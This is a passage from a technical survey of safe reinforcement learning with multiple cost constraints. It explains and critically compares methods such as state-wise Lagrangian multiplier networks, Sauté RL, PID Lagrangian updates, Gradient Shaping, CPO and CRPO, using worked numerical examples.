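A low EMCC does not make a policy safe. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone to its target. Its violations were short, so it had the lowest EMCC late in training, but its final cost was about 9 against a limit of 5. Comparing EMCC across types of algorithm is also doubtful, because the TRPO and CPO batches held 10 or 20 episodes and the SAC batches held one, and the largest value among 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode. So far, EMCC is only a way to compare training runs, and Eckel and colleagues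 leave an algorithm that reduces it directly for future work.

### One constraint for every state

Some requirements have to hold at every moment. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A state-wise constraint sets a limit w_i on each cost at each step:

c_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w_i for every i and every t

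The robot cannot earn permission to drop one glass by placing the previous hundred carefully.

However, checking the current step is often too late. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of emergency braking. A car that can brake at up to 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, it has done no harm yet, but no policy can prevent the crash.

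Ma and colleagues require the expected future cost, V_c(s), to be at most d from every starting state where some policy can achieve this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, apply a similar limit at every state the agent visits and set it based on how far ahead the agent should look. A cost of 1 that is certain to occur T steps ahead adds γ^T to the expected future cost, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 therefore rules out any violation that is certain to occur within the next 229 steps.

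Requiring the expected cost to stay within a limit from every starting state means setting one constraint per state. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent is equally likely to start in any of three states, from which its expected costs are 0, 5 and 40. The average is 15, which satisfies a single limit on the average, but the expected cost from the third state is above 25. A problem with 1,000 starting states has 1,000 constraints, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many, though all of them may come from a single cost signal.

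A Lagrangian method would need a multiplier for each of these constraints. Since it cannot store infinitely many numbers, Ma and colleagues use a function λ(s), which is a neural network that takes a state and returns a penalty weight. The quantity to maximise becomes

E_s[ V_r(s) − λ(s) (V_c(s) − d) ]

where V_r(s) is the expected return from state s. Training moves λ(s) up or down at each state just as it does an ordinary multiplier. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit that includes this method, passes the network's output through a function that keeps it positive.

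The multiplier λ(s) also shows how the limit affects each state. Its ideal value is zero in a comfortably safe state, and positive and finite where the limit keeps the policy from earning more reward. Where no policy can meet the limit, as with the car 30 metres from the obstacle, the violation persists, so the multiplier keeps growing. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat any value above 2 as infinite. In one episode, the multiplier was above 2 when moving blocks surrounded the robot, and it fell as the blocks moved away.

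The method was tested on two Safety Gym tasks with a 10% limit on the share of unsafe actions, by counting the test episodes that exceeded that limit.

| Method | Button with Point: reward / dangerous episodes in 100 | Goal with Car: reward / dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 / 3 | 7.5 / 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 52 | 12.5 / 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 / 66 | 11.0 / 47 |
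| CPO | 25.7 / 73 | 18.6 / 77 |

On the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average unsafe share of 9.8%, which satisfied the limit, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded it. Far fewer episodes exceeded the limit with Feasible Actor-Critic. The comparison somewhat favors that method, however, because its average unsafe share was only about 6%, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether the other methods would have done as well with a tighter average limit. Its constraint no longer averages over starting states, but it is still an expectation, so it averages over chance events after the start.

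The extra safety normally reduces reward. Ma and colleagues present a theorem that the best reward under state-wise limits is at least as high as under an average limit. But they also prove that, when every starting state can be made safe, any policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the average limit. The best reward under state-wise limits then cannot be higher than under the average limit, so both results can hold only if the two are equal. In both navigation tasks, their method earned the lowest reward of the four methods.

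Training λ(s) adds another network that can be wrong or unstable, and Ma and colleagues report oscillations. Zhang and colleagues avoid this extra network by applying a fixed penalty κ to any expected future cost above the limit. This gives the same solution as long as κ is at least as large as the highest multiplier in any state. They use κ = 5 on all their tasks, although no finite value is large enough if some states can't be made safe. They then correct the actions that remain unsafe, which has its own scaling problems.

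Multiplier networks have since worked with camera images on real robots (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*). The constraint keeps the robot close to what a human operator would do, and it is tighter in states where the operator acts consistently. The robots reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed. This is encouraging for λ(s) in large state spaces, but the constraint did not involve a safety cost.

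### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Another approach keeps a limit on the total but requires every episode to satisfy it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this by telling the agent how much of its budget is left. The name is short for "safety augmented". The agent's state gains a number z, which starts at 1 and changes at each step according to

z' = (z − c/d) / γ

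where c is the cost at that step, d is the budget for the episode and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 1 and d = 25, each unsafe step uses up 1/25 of the budget. After 10 unsafe steps z is 0.6, after 25 it is zero, and one more makes it negative.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. After 100 safe steps with γ = 0.99, z has grown from 1 to 2.73, because later costs count for less and the same allowance covers 2.73 times as much. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for costs in their experiments, which keeps z from rising above 1.

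Because costs are never negative, an overspent budget stays overspent. The algorithm can therefore replace the reward with a large fixed penalty whenever the remaining budget z is below zero, and train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. If the penalty is infinite, any policy with a finite score must stay within the budget with probability one, but this holds only approximately when the penalty is finite.

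In a task where the agent balances a double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The Sauté version of TRPO had the best overall result. When Sootla and colleagues removed z but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious and left part of its budget unused because it couldn't observe how much remained. In a simpler pendulum task with similar starting positions, removing z made little difference. On Safety Gym, a few episodes still went over the budget, and a few others earned very little because the robot abandoned the task to stay safe.

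The size of the penalty is a weak point. Sootla and colleagues found fewer bad episodes as they raised it from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and above, which they attributed to numerical problems. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that the penalty is the same for a small excess as for a large one, so an agent that has gone over its budget learns little about how to do less harm. They use a running count for the same purpose as z, but combine it with a penalty that grows with the excess.

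Each additional budget needs its own entry in the state:

z_i' = (z_i − c_i/d_i) / γ for i = 1, …, m

A single number for the remaining budget would not be enough, because an agent that is still allowed many light contacts but no collisions should behave differently from one that is still allowed many collisions but no light contacts. With m budgets, the state gains m dimensions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also give their policy one extra input per constraint, a multiplier, but the multipliers track violations over the long run rather than the budget left in the current episode.

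A richer safety requirement enlarges the state space in this way. The extra inputs add little computation for a neural network, since Sootla and colleagues' Point robot has 46 readings and three budgets would make 49. But learning how to act on them may take much more data. If ten levels of each budget call for different behaviour, three budgets multiply the number of situations by 1,000, and six multiply it by a million. Sootla and colleagues did not test multiple constraints and accept that a Lagrangian method may need less data. They suggest that the known update for z could make up some of the difference. For instance, a step recorded with half the budget left also shows how the robot would have moved with a quarter left.

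### When one total is the right requirement

For some costs, a single limit on the total is what the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues consider such limits suitable for energy and other resources, and limits at every step indispensable for avoiding accidents. If three motors share a battery, a joule counts the same whichever motor uses it. Giving each motor a third of the battery would rule out a policy in which one motor uses half and the other two use very little, even though the battery could supply it. The allowed region is bounded by a sloping line, and separate limits would distort that region.

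The order of the costs does not matter if a battery only has to last until the end of the episode. A company that pays for the electricity used in thousands of episodes can reasonably limit the average per episode. But energy saved on other flights does not help a drone whose battery runs out in mid-air, so the drone needs a limit for each flight, though still only one cost signal.

If a warehouse owner cares about scratched boxes and broken shelves only because of the repair bill, the bill is the right cost signal, since a dollar of either kind of damage matters equally. This works less well for injuries to people, because a designer would have to decide how many fewer scratched boxes make up for an injury.

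## What goes wrong with learned penalty weights when there are several costs?

Even with a single cost, learning the penalty weight can make the policy swing between too dangerous and too cautious, and the final policy may exceed a cost limit although the training run as a whole stays within it. With several costs, there are more weights to tune, and the penalties can also cancel or reinforce one another.

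### Why the last policy can break the limit

In the two-route example, the routes score the same at λ = 4/3, so the robot switches routes whenever λ crosses that value. With a smaller step size of η = 0.001, λ stays much closer to 4/3, but the policy still alternates between costs of 4 and 1, and only the average over many updates meets the limit of 2.

Most guarantees for Lagrangian methods concern this average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such guarantees hold for a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from the training run at random and then follows it. A mixture policy requires storing every policy and meets the limit only on average over the random pick. If a company gave each of its robots a policy picked this way, about a third of them would always take the fast route, at twice the permitted cost.

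One remedy is to reward the agent for some randomness. The algorithm adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best probability of taking the fast route is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 3λ)/τ))

Here 4 − 3λ is the fast route's score minus the slow route's, and p changes smoothly with λ. With τ = 1, raising λ from 1.5 to 1.6 lowers p from 0.38 to 0.31 and the expected cost from 2.13 to 1.93. The usual multiplier update with η = 0.1 now settles at λ = 1.56, where p is 1/3 and the cost is 2, so a single policy has the right mixture. If the bonus is too weak, much of the swing returns. With τ = 0.1, for example, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.4 cuts the cost from 3.19 to 1.36. A bonus that is too strong generally lowers reward, but not in this example, because the limit alone determines p.

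The bonus lets theorists prove that the last policy is good, a property called last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves fast convergence for one constraint using an update that anticipates the next step instead of the bonus. Lu and colleagues object that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Proofs are harder with several constraints because they have to bound every violation at once. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) does this for any number of constraints, but in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the number of policy updates it needs grows as 1/ε^10, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error would therefore take about 1,000 times as many updates. Their own method needs roughly 1/ε^3.5, or about 11 times as many updates to halve the error, if it starts from a good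 policy. On a small problem with two choices, much like the two routes, it converged while a standard method kept oscillating.

### The penalty arrives late

A neural network policy usually changes gradually, so it doesn't jump between routes like the robot in the example. It can still oscillate because the multiplier responds late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analyse this with control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, known as integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the penalty pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier then falls until the cost has climbed back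 to the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to keep the cost from exceeding it.

Their remedy adds two terms. Let Δ be the current cost minus the limit, I the running sum of Δ with a floor at zero, and ∂ the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID its name. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. The table compares how two rules respond to the same falling costs, with a limit of 25 and K_I = 0.01.

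| Update | Cost | Integral term only | With a proportional term, K_P = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The proportional term makes the penalty strong immediately and weakens it as the cost falls toward the limit. The derivative term acts even earlier, raising the penalty if the cost rises from 10 to 20, for example, even though the cost is still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term because the other two are zero when the cost stays exactly at its limit, even though some penalty may still be needed there.

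They tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. On the level 2 Goal task with the four-legged Doggo, raising K_I reduced the oscillations but also the reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. In all four environments where they varied K_I, the proportional term reduced total violation during training for every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in Doggo's Button task.

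Achiam (2021) writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CPO's limitations in Safety Gym led him to try this different direction. However, the new results do not show that Doggo can meet the usual cost limit of 25. Doggo's limit was 50 in the Goal task and up to 200 in the Button task, and a limit of 200 allows unsafe behaviour on a fifth of all steps.

The benefit has not always appeared in other tests. Sootla and colleagues tuned a PID version extensively and found no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian. On a Goal task with Car, both earned a reward of 2.91. The PID version had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

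### Other ways to steady one multiplier

The integral term can also grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this problem for tight limits and unsafe initial policies. If the cost exceeds its limit by 50 for the first 100 updates, the running sum reaches 5,000. If the cost then stays 5 below the limit, the sum takes another 1,000 updates to return to zero, and the agent is too cautious in the meantime. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gradually gives older violations less weight. But the main advantage of a sum is that it maintains the penalty when the cost settles at its limit. The average decays to zero there, and so does the penalty, so a policy that needs a lasting penalty will settle slightly above the limit.

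*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates how much other influences, such as the agent's own learning, raise or lower the cost, and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. Its tests so far are all in simulation.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to a jump in the multiplier. Suppose an algorithm holds the policy fixed and looks for the multiplier between 0 and some maximum that minimises λ(d − J_c). If the cost is slightly above the limit, the answer is the maximum, and if it is slightly below, the answer is zero. The ordinary update avoids the jump by taking small steps, which is why it lags. Yu and colleagues change the quantity to be minimised so that the best multiplier varies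 smoothly, and then solve for it directly at each update. Between its two extremes, the new multiplier satisfies

λ = β (J_c + m(λ) − d)

where m(λ) is another average of the episodes' costs, with more weight on episodes that have a high reward after the penalty. The constant β sets how strongly the multiplier responds. Because of the extra term m, the penalty can begin before the average cost reaches the limit. If both averages are 15 and the limit is 25, the bracket is already positive at λ = 0.

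This removes the multiplier's step size but adds the constant β. Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy for their entropy-regularised problem if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by m at that multiplier. Since nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance, the designer still has to tune a penalty strength. Yu and colleagues tested the method, which handles one constraint, on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only first-person camera images. It met the average cost limit and had a higher average reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings.

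### Several multipliers at once

In principle, the same update works with any number of costs, since each multiplier's update uses only its own cost and limit, but one step size rarely suits costs in different units. If a designer measures a cost in centimetres instead of metres, the cost and its limit become 100 times larger, so each update changes the multiplier 100 times as much. The multiplier then multiplies a cost that is also 100 times larger, so each update changes the penalty 10,000 times as much. A step size that works well for collisions could therefore make a penalty on distance unstable.

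Dividing each cost by its limit makes the units irrelevant, but this is impossible when the limit is zero. Stooke and colleagues propose another correction for a similar problem, balancing reward against cost. If all rewards are ten times larger, the best multiplier and the right settings for its controller are ten times larger too. They therefore multiply the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. (A gradient is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters increases a quantity fastest, and its length is the rate of increase.) With this correction, training on the level 1 Goal task with Point ran almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The same ratio could be computed for each of several costs, but their experiments used only one cost.

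Even one multiplier is sensitive to its starting value and step size, as both Ji and colleagues and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page note. With several costs, the same setting can be too high for one cost and too low for another. The costs may also become relevant at different times. A warehouse robot can't break shelves until it learns to reach them, so its multiplier for broken shelves stays at zero until then.

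PID control makes this tuning harder, as *CSPO* notes, because it replaces one step size with three constants. Ji and colleagues found that the multiplier can oscillate if the proportional or derivative constant is too large, and respond too slowly if either is too small. Testing every combination of five values per constant takes 125 training runs for one cost and 15,625 for two.

The multipliers also affect one another through the policy. A higher penalty on collisions may make the robot take longer detours and use more energy, which in turn raises the energy multiplier. The final policy can then be well within one limit and far above another.

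A multiplier network gives every state its own penalty weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a network makes oscillation worse, partly because raising the penalty at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby. As a remedy, the paper adds an augmented Lagrangian, which is usually a penalty on the squared violation. Stooke and colleagues show that for an ordinary multiplier, a squared penalty damps oscillation in much the same way as their proportional term.

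### Penalties that cancel or double up

Even well-tuned multipliers can interfere with one another because all the penalties act on the same policy. For example, a policy with two parameters might have two costs with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.44). Both gradients have a length of about 1 but point in nearly opposite directions. If both multipliers are 1, the gradients add up to (0.1, 0.44). A small step against this sum reduces each cost only about a tenth as fast as a step against that cost's gradient alone.

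If the first multiplier is 2 and the second is 1, the weighted sum is (1.1, 0.44). A step against it reduces the first cost quickly but raises the second, because the first penalty outweighs the second. The second multiplier then grows until the second penalty outweighs the first. The policy can swing back and forth this way even though some directions would reduce both costs.

Suppose two penalties have gradients (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2). These point in almost the same direction, so their sum, (1.98, 0.2), is nearly twice as long as either. If the reward gradient is (1.5, 0), subtracting only the first penalty gradient leaves a first component of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the policy still moves towards higher reward. Subtracting both leaves 1.5 − 1.98 = −0.48, so the policy moves towards lower reward.

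Penalizing the same cost twice need not change the best policy, because two multipliers of 0.5 have the same effect as one multiplier of 1, and the updates can lower them once the costs are within their limits. During training, however, if both multipliers start at the same value and use the same step size, their combined penalty grows twice as fast as a single one would. With ten identical costs, it would grow ten times as fast and could overshoot, as it can with a large step size.

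### Gradient Shaping

In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose removing some of the overlapping and opposing gradients before each policy update. They compare gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine of their cost gradients is at least a threshold κ, conflicting if it is at most −σ, and independent if it is within a chosen distance of zero. The cosines in the examples above are 0.98 and −0.90.

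These labels depend on the current policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they describe, staying in lane helps to avoid a collision, so those two constraints are redundant, but it conflicts with the minimum speed. These relationships could be different on an empty road.

At each update, the algorithm works as follows:

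1. It puts the N constraints in random order and computes the cosine similarity between their gradients.
2. It starts a candidate set with the first constraint's gradient, multiplied by that constraint's multiplier.
3. It goes through the other constraints in order and adds each one only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any constraint already in the set.
4. It picks one gradient from the set at random, multiplies it by the size of the set divided by N, and uses the result as the whole penalty for that update.

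Suppose the three constraints have gradients (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2) and (−0.9, 0.44), and both thresholds are 0.7. Every pair is then redundant or conflicting, so only the first constraint in the random order enters the set, and the algorithm applies that constraint's penalty at a third of full strength. Over many updates with fixed multipliers, each constraint's average weight is one-ninth of its weight in a plain sum.

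Yao and colleagues compared Gradient Shaping with three simpler rules: summing all the gradients, picking one constraint at random, and using only the most violated constraint. The random rule is a Lagrangian adaptation of the CRPO algorithm. They used two kinds of task, driving or flying in a circle (Circle) and reaching a goal (Goal), and added costs because the original environments had only one. Versions with two costs have one for collisions or crossing a boundary and another for driving too fast. Versions with three also penalise driving too slowly, which is likely to conflict with the upper speed limit.

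They tried four Lagrangian algorithms on the Circle tasks and only PPO-Lagrangian on the Goal tasks. Each result is an average over five random seeds and 20 episodes. The second number in each cell below is the cost furthest above its limit, divided by that limit, so 1 means the cost is exactly at its limit.

| Task and number of costs | Gradient Shaping | Sum of all gradients | One at random | Largest violation |
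|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal, 2 | 16.74 / 0.84 | 1.54 / 1.03 | 18.27 / 1.75 | 6.76 / 1.39 |
| Car-Goal, 2 | 30.57 / 1.11 | 0.18 / 1.12 | 31.35 / 1.03 | 2.65 / 1.20 |
| Point-Goal, 3 | 18.09 / 1.04 | 7.26 / 0.85 | 19.11 / 1.68 | 1.35 / 1.19 |
| Car-Goal, 3 | 2.22 / 0.98 | −2.22 / 1.28 | 9.75 / 1.93 | −1.15 / 1.63 |

On Point-Goal with two costs, summing and shaping both kept costs near the limit, but shaping earned more than ten times the reward. Picking a constraint at random earned slightly more reward than shaping, but its cost was 1.75 times the limit. Yao and colleagues explain that random picking can neglect a constraint when many of the others are alike. If nine constraints concern collisions and one concerns speed, the algorithm considers speed in only one update in ten.

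However, random picking did about as well as shaping on Car-Goal with two costs, so most of the improvement over summing on that task may come from using one penalty at a time rather than from comparing the gradients. The improvement may also arise because summing applies a much larger total penalty for the same multipliers. Dividing the sum by the number of constraints would have tested this simply, but none of the three baselines does so.

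The results on Car-Goal with three costs are inconclusive. The reward was 2.22 for shaping and −2.22 for summing, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 5.20 reported for each. Some averages in the paper don't match the individual results. For example, the paper gives an average reward of 1.72 for summing on the two Goal tasks with two costs, but the individual rewards average 0.86.

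On the Circle tasks, the benefit of shaping depended on the number of costs and the underlying algorithm. With two costs and the Ball robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 272 with shaping and 260 with summing, so shaping helped little. With three costs, it earned 214 with shaping and 41 with summing, and costs were close to the limit in both cases. DDPG-Lagrangian, which learns from stored experience, earned 395 with shaping and 355 with summing on the same three-cost task, so a summed penalty can still work when costs conflict.

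The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Yao and colleagues bound the average squared length of the penalty gradient, which should be small when training has settled. Longer training shrinks one part of the bound, but another part equals G² times the average number of constraints removed per update, where G is the largest length they allow for any cost gradient. If the algorithm removes at least one constraint per update on average, this part alone is at least G². The bound also leaves out the reward, and it doesn't show that the final policy meets its cost limits.

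### Does Gradient Shaping work with many constraints?

To test larger numbers of constraints, Yao and colleagues added costs to the three-cost Circle task with Ball. Gradient Shaping kept reward and cost fairly steady as the number grew, while the summing and largest-violation methods failed to learn safe policies. But the added constraints were near-copies of the existing ones, with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions. Gradient Shaping is designed to remove near-copies, so the test gives little evidence about how it handles many different constraints.

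If ten constraints were all independent, the algorithm would keep all of them and apply one at random, at full strength, in each update. Each constraint would then influence only a tenth of the updates. This is the same as the random rule, which often exceeded its limits in these experiments.

Computation also grows with the number of constraints, because the algorithm needs a separate gradient for every cost and may have to compare every pair. That is up to 3 comparisons for 3 constraints, 45 for 10 and 4,950 for 100. Yao and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation. The method also keeps the multipliers, so the designer still has to choose their step sizes and starting values, along with the two new thresholds.

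### When limits or costs change after training

A designer may want to change a limit after the policy has learned to meet the old one. The policy then has to change, which usually means more training, even if the best multiplier stays the same. In the two-route example, raising the limit from 2 to 3 raises the correct probability of taking the fast route from 1/3 to 2/3, but the best multiplier stays at 4/3.

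The problem is harder still if the costs change, for example because someone moves a shelf. A cost critic's prediction combines where the robot is likely to go with how costly those places are, so a new layout makes the prediction wrong even if the robot moves as before. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) separates these two parts with a successor representation, which records an agent's expected number of visits to each state after a given action, with later visits counting for less.

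Suppose a robot expects to spend 2 steps near shelf A and 0.5 near shelf B if it turns left, and 0.2 and 3 if it turns right. If only shelf A holds fragile goods and each step near them costs 1, the expected cost is 2 for turning left and 0.2 for turning right. If the owner moves the fragile goods to shelf B, the expected costs become 0.5 and 3. The robot can calculate these new costs from the expected step counts it has already learned.

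With too many states to list, the method learns a set of features φ(s, a) that describe each state and action, and a network M(s, a) that predicts their discounted future total. The costs and their expected future totals are then

c(s, a) ≈ w φ(s, a) and K(s, a) ≈ w M(s, a)

where w has one row of weights per cost. A changed cost requires new weights, which the agent can fit to single steps without waiting for whole episodes. Several costs can share M, so the method doesn't need a separate critic network for each. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus λK, which means it can also respond to a new multiplier without retraining a network on the combined reward and penalty.

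This works only if the learned features can describe the new cost. M also depends on the current policy, because it predicts where the agent will go if it keeps following that policy. Once the robot starts to avoid shelf B, M's predictions become less accurate and M needs more training. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent takes the highest-scoring action, so it can still switch between routes when λ crosses a threshold.

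Girstl and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional map with four possible moves, one cost and a limit of 5, using ten random seeds. They report that it adapted to new cost layouts within a few interactions and otherwise performed about as well as established algorithms. They acknowledge that the environment is much simpler than the problems modern reinforcement learning addresses. Because the environment had only one cost, they could not test whether sharing M helps when there are several.

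## Can several constraints be enforced without learned penalty weights?

An algorithm can calculate new penalty weights at every update instead of adjusting old ones, or it can use no weights. Both approaches allow several constraints, but they have difficulty when the policy already violates its limits, because a small change may not be enough to satisfy them all.

### How Constrained Policy Optimization chooses a step

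Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the full problem with a simpler one at each update. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. If the change is small, reward rises by about g·x and cost i by about b_i·x, where g and b_i are the gradients of reward and cost. Let c_i be the amount by which cost i currently exceeds its limit, which is negative if the cost is below the limit. The algorithm, CPO for short, then looks for the step x that will

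maximise g·x subject to c_i + b_i·x ≤ 0 for every i, and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The last condition is the trust region. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ sets how much alteration is allowed. The best step has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − Σ λ_i b_i) / μ

Here λ_i is the multiplier on cost i, as in a Lagrangian method, and μ is the multiplier on the trust region, which sets the step length. CPO calculates all of them from the current gradients, so they have no learning rate to tune and do not accumulate past violations.

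With one constraint, the answer is a formula. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the limit restricts the step, then

μ = √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + μc)/s

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.005, so the step x can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (1, 1), the cost gradient is (1, 0), and the cost is 0.02 below its limit. The best step for reward alone is (0.071, 0.071), which would put the cost 0.051 above the limit. The formulas give μ = 10.2 and λ = 0.80, so CPO takes the step (0.02, 0.098) instead. The cost ends up exactly at its limit, and most of the step changes the second parameter, which raises reward without affecting the cost.

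With several constraints, the algorithm doesn't know in advance which limits will restrict the step, and ten constraints allow 1,024 combinations. A numerical solver can find the multipliers without trying them all, by choosing μ > 0 and λ_i ≥ 0 to maximise

−(q − 2rᵀλ + λᵀSλ)/(2μ) + λᵀc − μδ

With m constraints, r, c and λ are vectors with one entry per constraint, and S is an m × m matrix with entries S_ij = b_iᵀH⁻¹b_j. A negative S_ij means that a step that lowers cost i tends to raise cost j. This dual problem has only m + 1 unknowns. The humanoid policy in Achiam and colleagues' experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so with ten constraints the solver would have to find 11 numbers instead of about 9,000.

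Achiam and colleagues prove that, if CPO could solve each update without approximation, the new policy's cost would exceed its limit by at most

√(2δ) γ ε_i / (1 − γ)²

where ε_i is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. This is a weak guarantee in practice. With the settings in their experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 5,600 ε_i. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 200, so the bound says nothing useful unless ε_i is below about 0.036.

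In its original tests, each with a single constraint, CPO kept costs close to the limit on robots with up to ten controls, but later experiments in Safety Gym failed to reproduce this result. Most of the original tests also added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. This stricter cost made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors.

### When no permitted step meets every limit

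Suppose two costs are each 0.05 above their limits and have the nearly opposite gradients from the previous section, (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.44). If the trust region allows steps of length up to 0.1, one step can easily bring either cost down to its limit. Bringing both down takes a step of (−0.05, −0.216), whose length is 0.222, more than twice the maximum. CPO's problem then has no solution, even though a policy that meets both limits may exist a few steps away.

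This can happen at the start of training, since a randomly initialised policy may be unsafe, or later, after an update based on bad estimates. Each added constraint makes this more likely because constraints can only remove steps from the set CPO may choose from.

Achiam and colleagues provide a recovery step for one constraint, in which the algorithm ignores reward and takes the longest permitted step that reduces the cost. They don't give an equivalent for several constraints, where reducing one cost may raise another.

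### Reducing one violated cost at a time

The simplest approach is to reduce one violated cost per update, as *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does. At each update, CRPO estimates every cost under the current policy. If no cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, it takes a step to increase reward and adds the current policy to a list of candidates. Otherwise, it picks any cost that does and takes a step to reduce that cost alone. At the end, it returns a candidate chosen at random.

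CRPO has no multipliers and can start from an unsafe policy. It also avoids the lag of a Lagrangian multiplier, because it returns to maximizing reward as soon as every cost is back within its limit. However, the ratio of cost-reducing steps to reward steps acts somewhat like a penalty weight. If a policy near its collision limit needs one collision-reducing step for every three reward steps of the same step size, the combined effect is roughly that of a multiplier of 1/3.

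For problems small enough for a table, Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, both the lost reward and the excess over each limit are at most of the order of

√(number of states × number of actions) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many updates, and more than four times as much computation, because each update also needs a longer estimation phase of roughly T steps. The number of constraints doesn't appear in the bound. Like many guarantees for Lagrangian methods, this one applies to a policy drawn at random from the training run. But CRPO draws only from policies whose estimated costs were all close to or below their limits. Unless those estimates are wrong, it can't return a policy that far exceeds a limit and looks safe only when averaged with others.

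For a certain kind of neural network, Xu and colleagues show the same 1/√T rate, plus an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. In an earlier analysis of a Lagrangian method, the constraint violation fell as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.

In tests on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints, CRPO held the costs almost exactly at their limits. A Lagrangian method with the best step size found also met the limits in the end, but its costs first swung above and below them, and it earned less reward. Changing CRPO's tolerance over a wide range made little difference.

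A step to reduce one cost uses only that cost's gradient, so it can raise the others. In the example above, a full step against the first cost's gradient lowers that cost by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.09. The next step, against the second cost's gradient, undoes most of that reduction.

### Keeping away from the limits with a barrier

A barrier method tries to prevent violations instead of repairing them. *IPO* (2019), short for Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds one term per constraint to the objective of PPO:

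log(d_i − J_ci) / t

As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the penalty for approaching the limit grows. The constant t sets how sharply the penalty increases.

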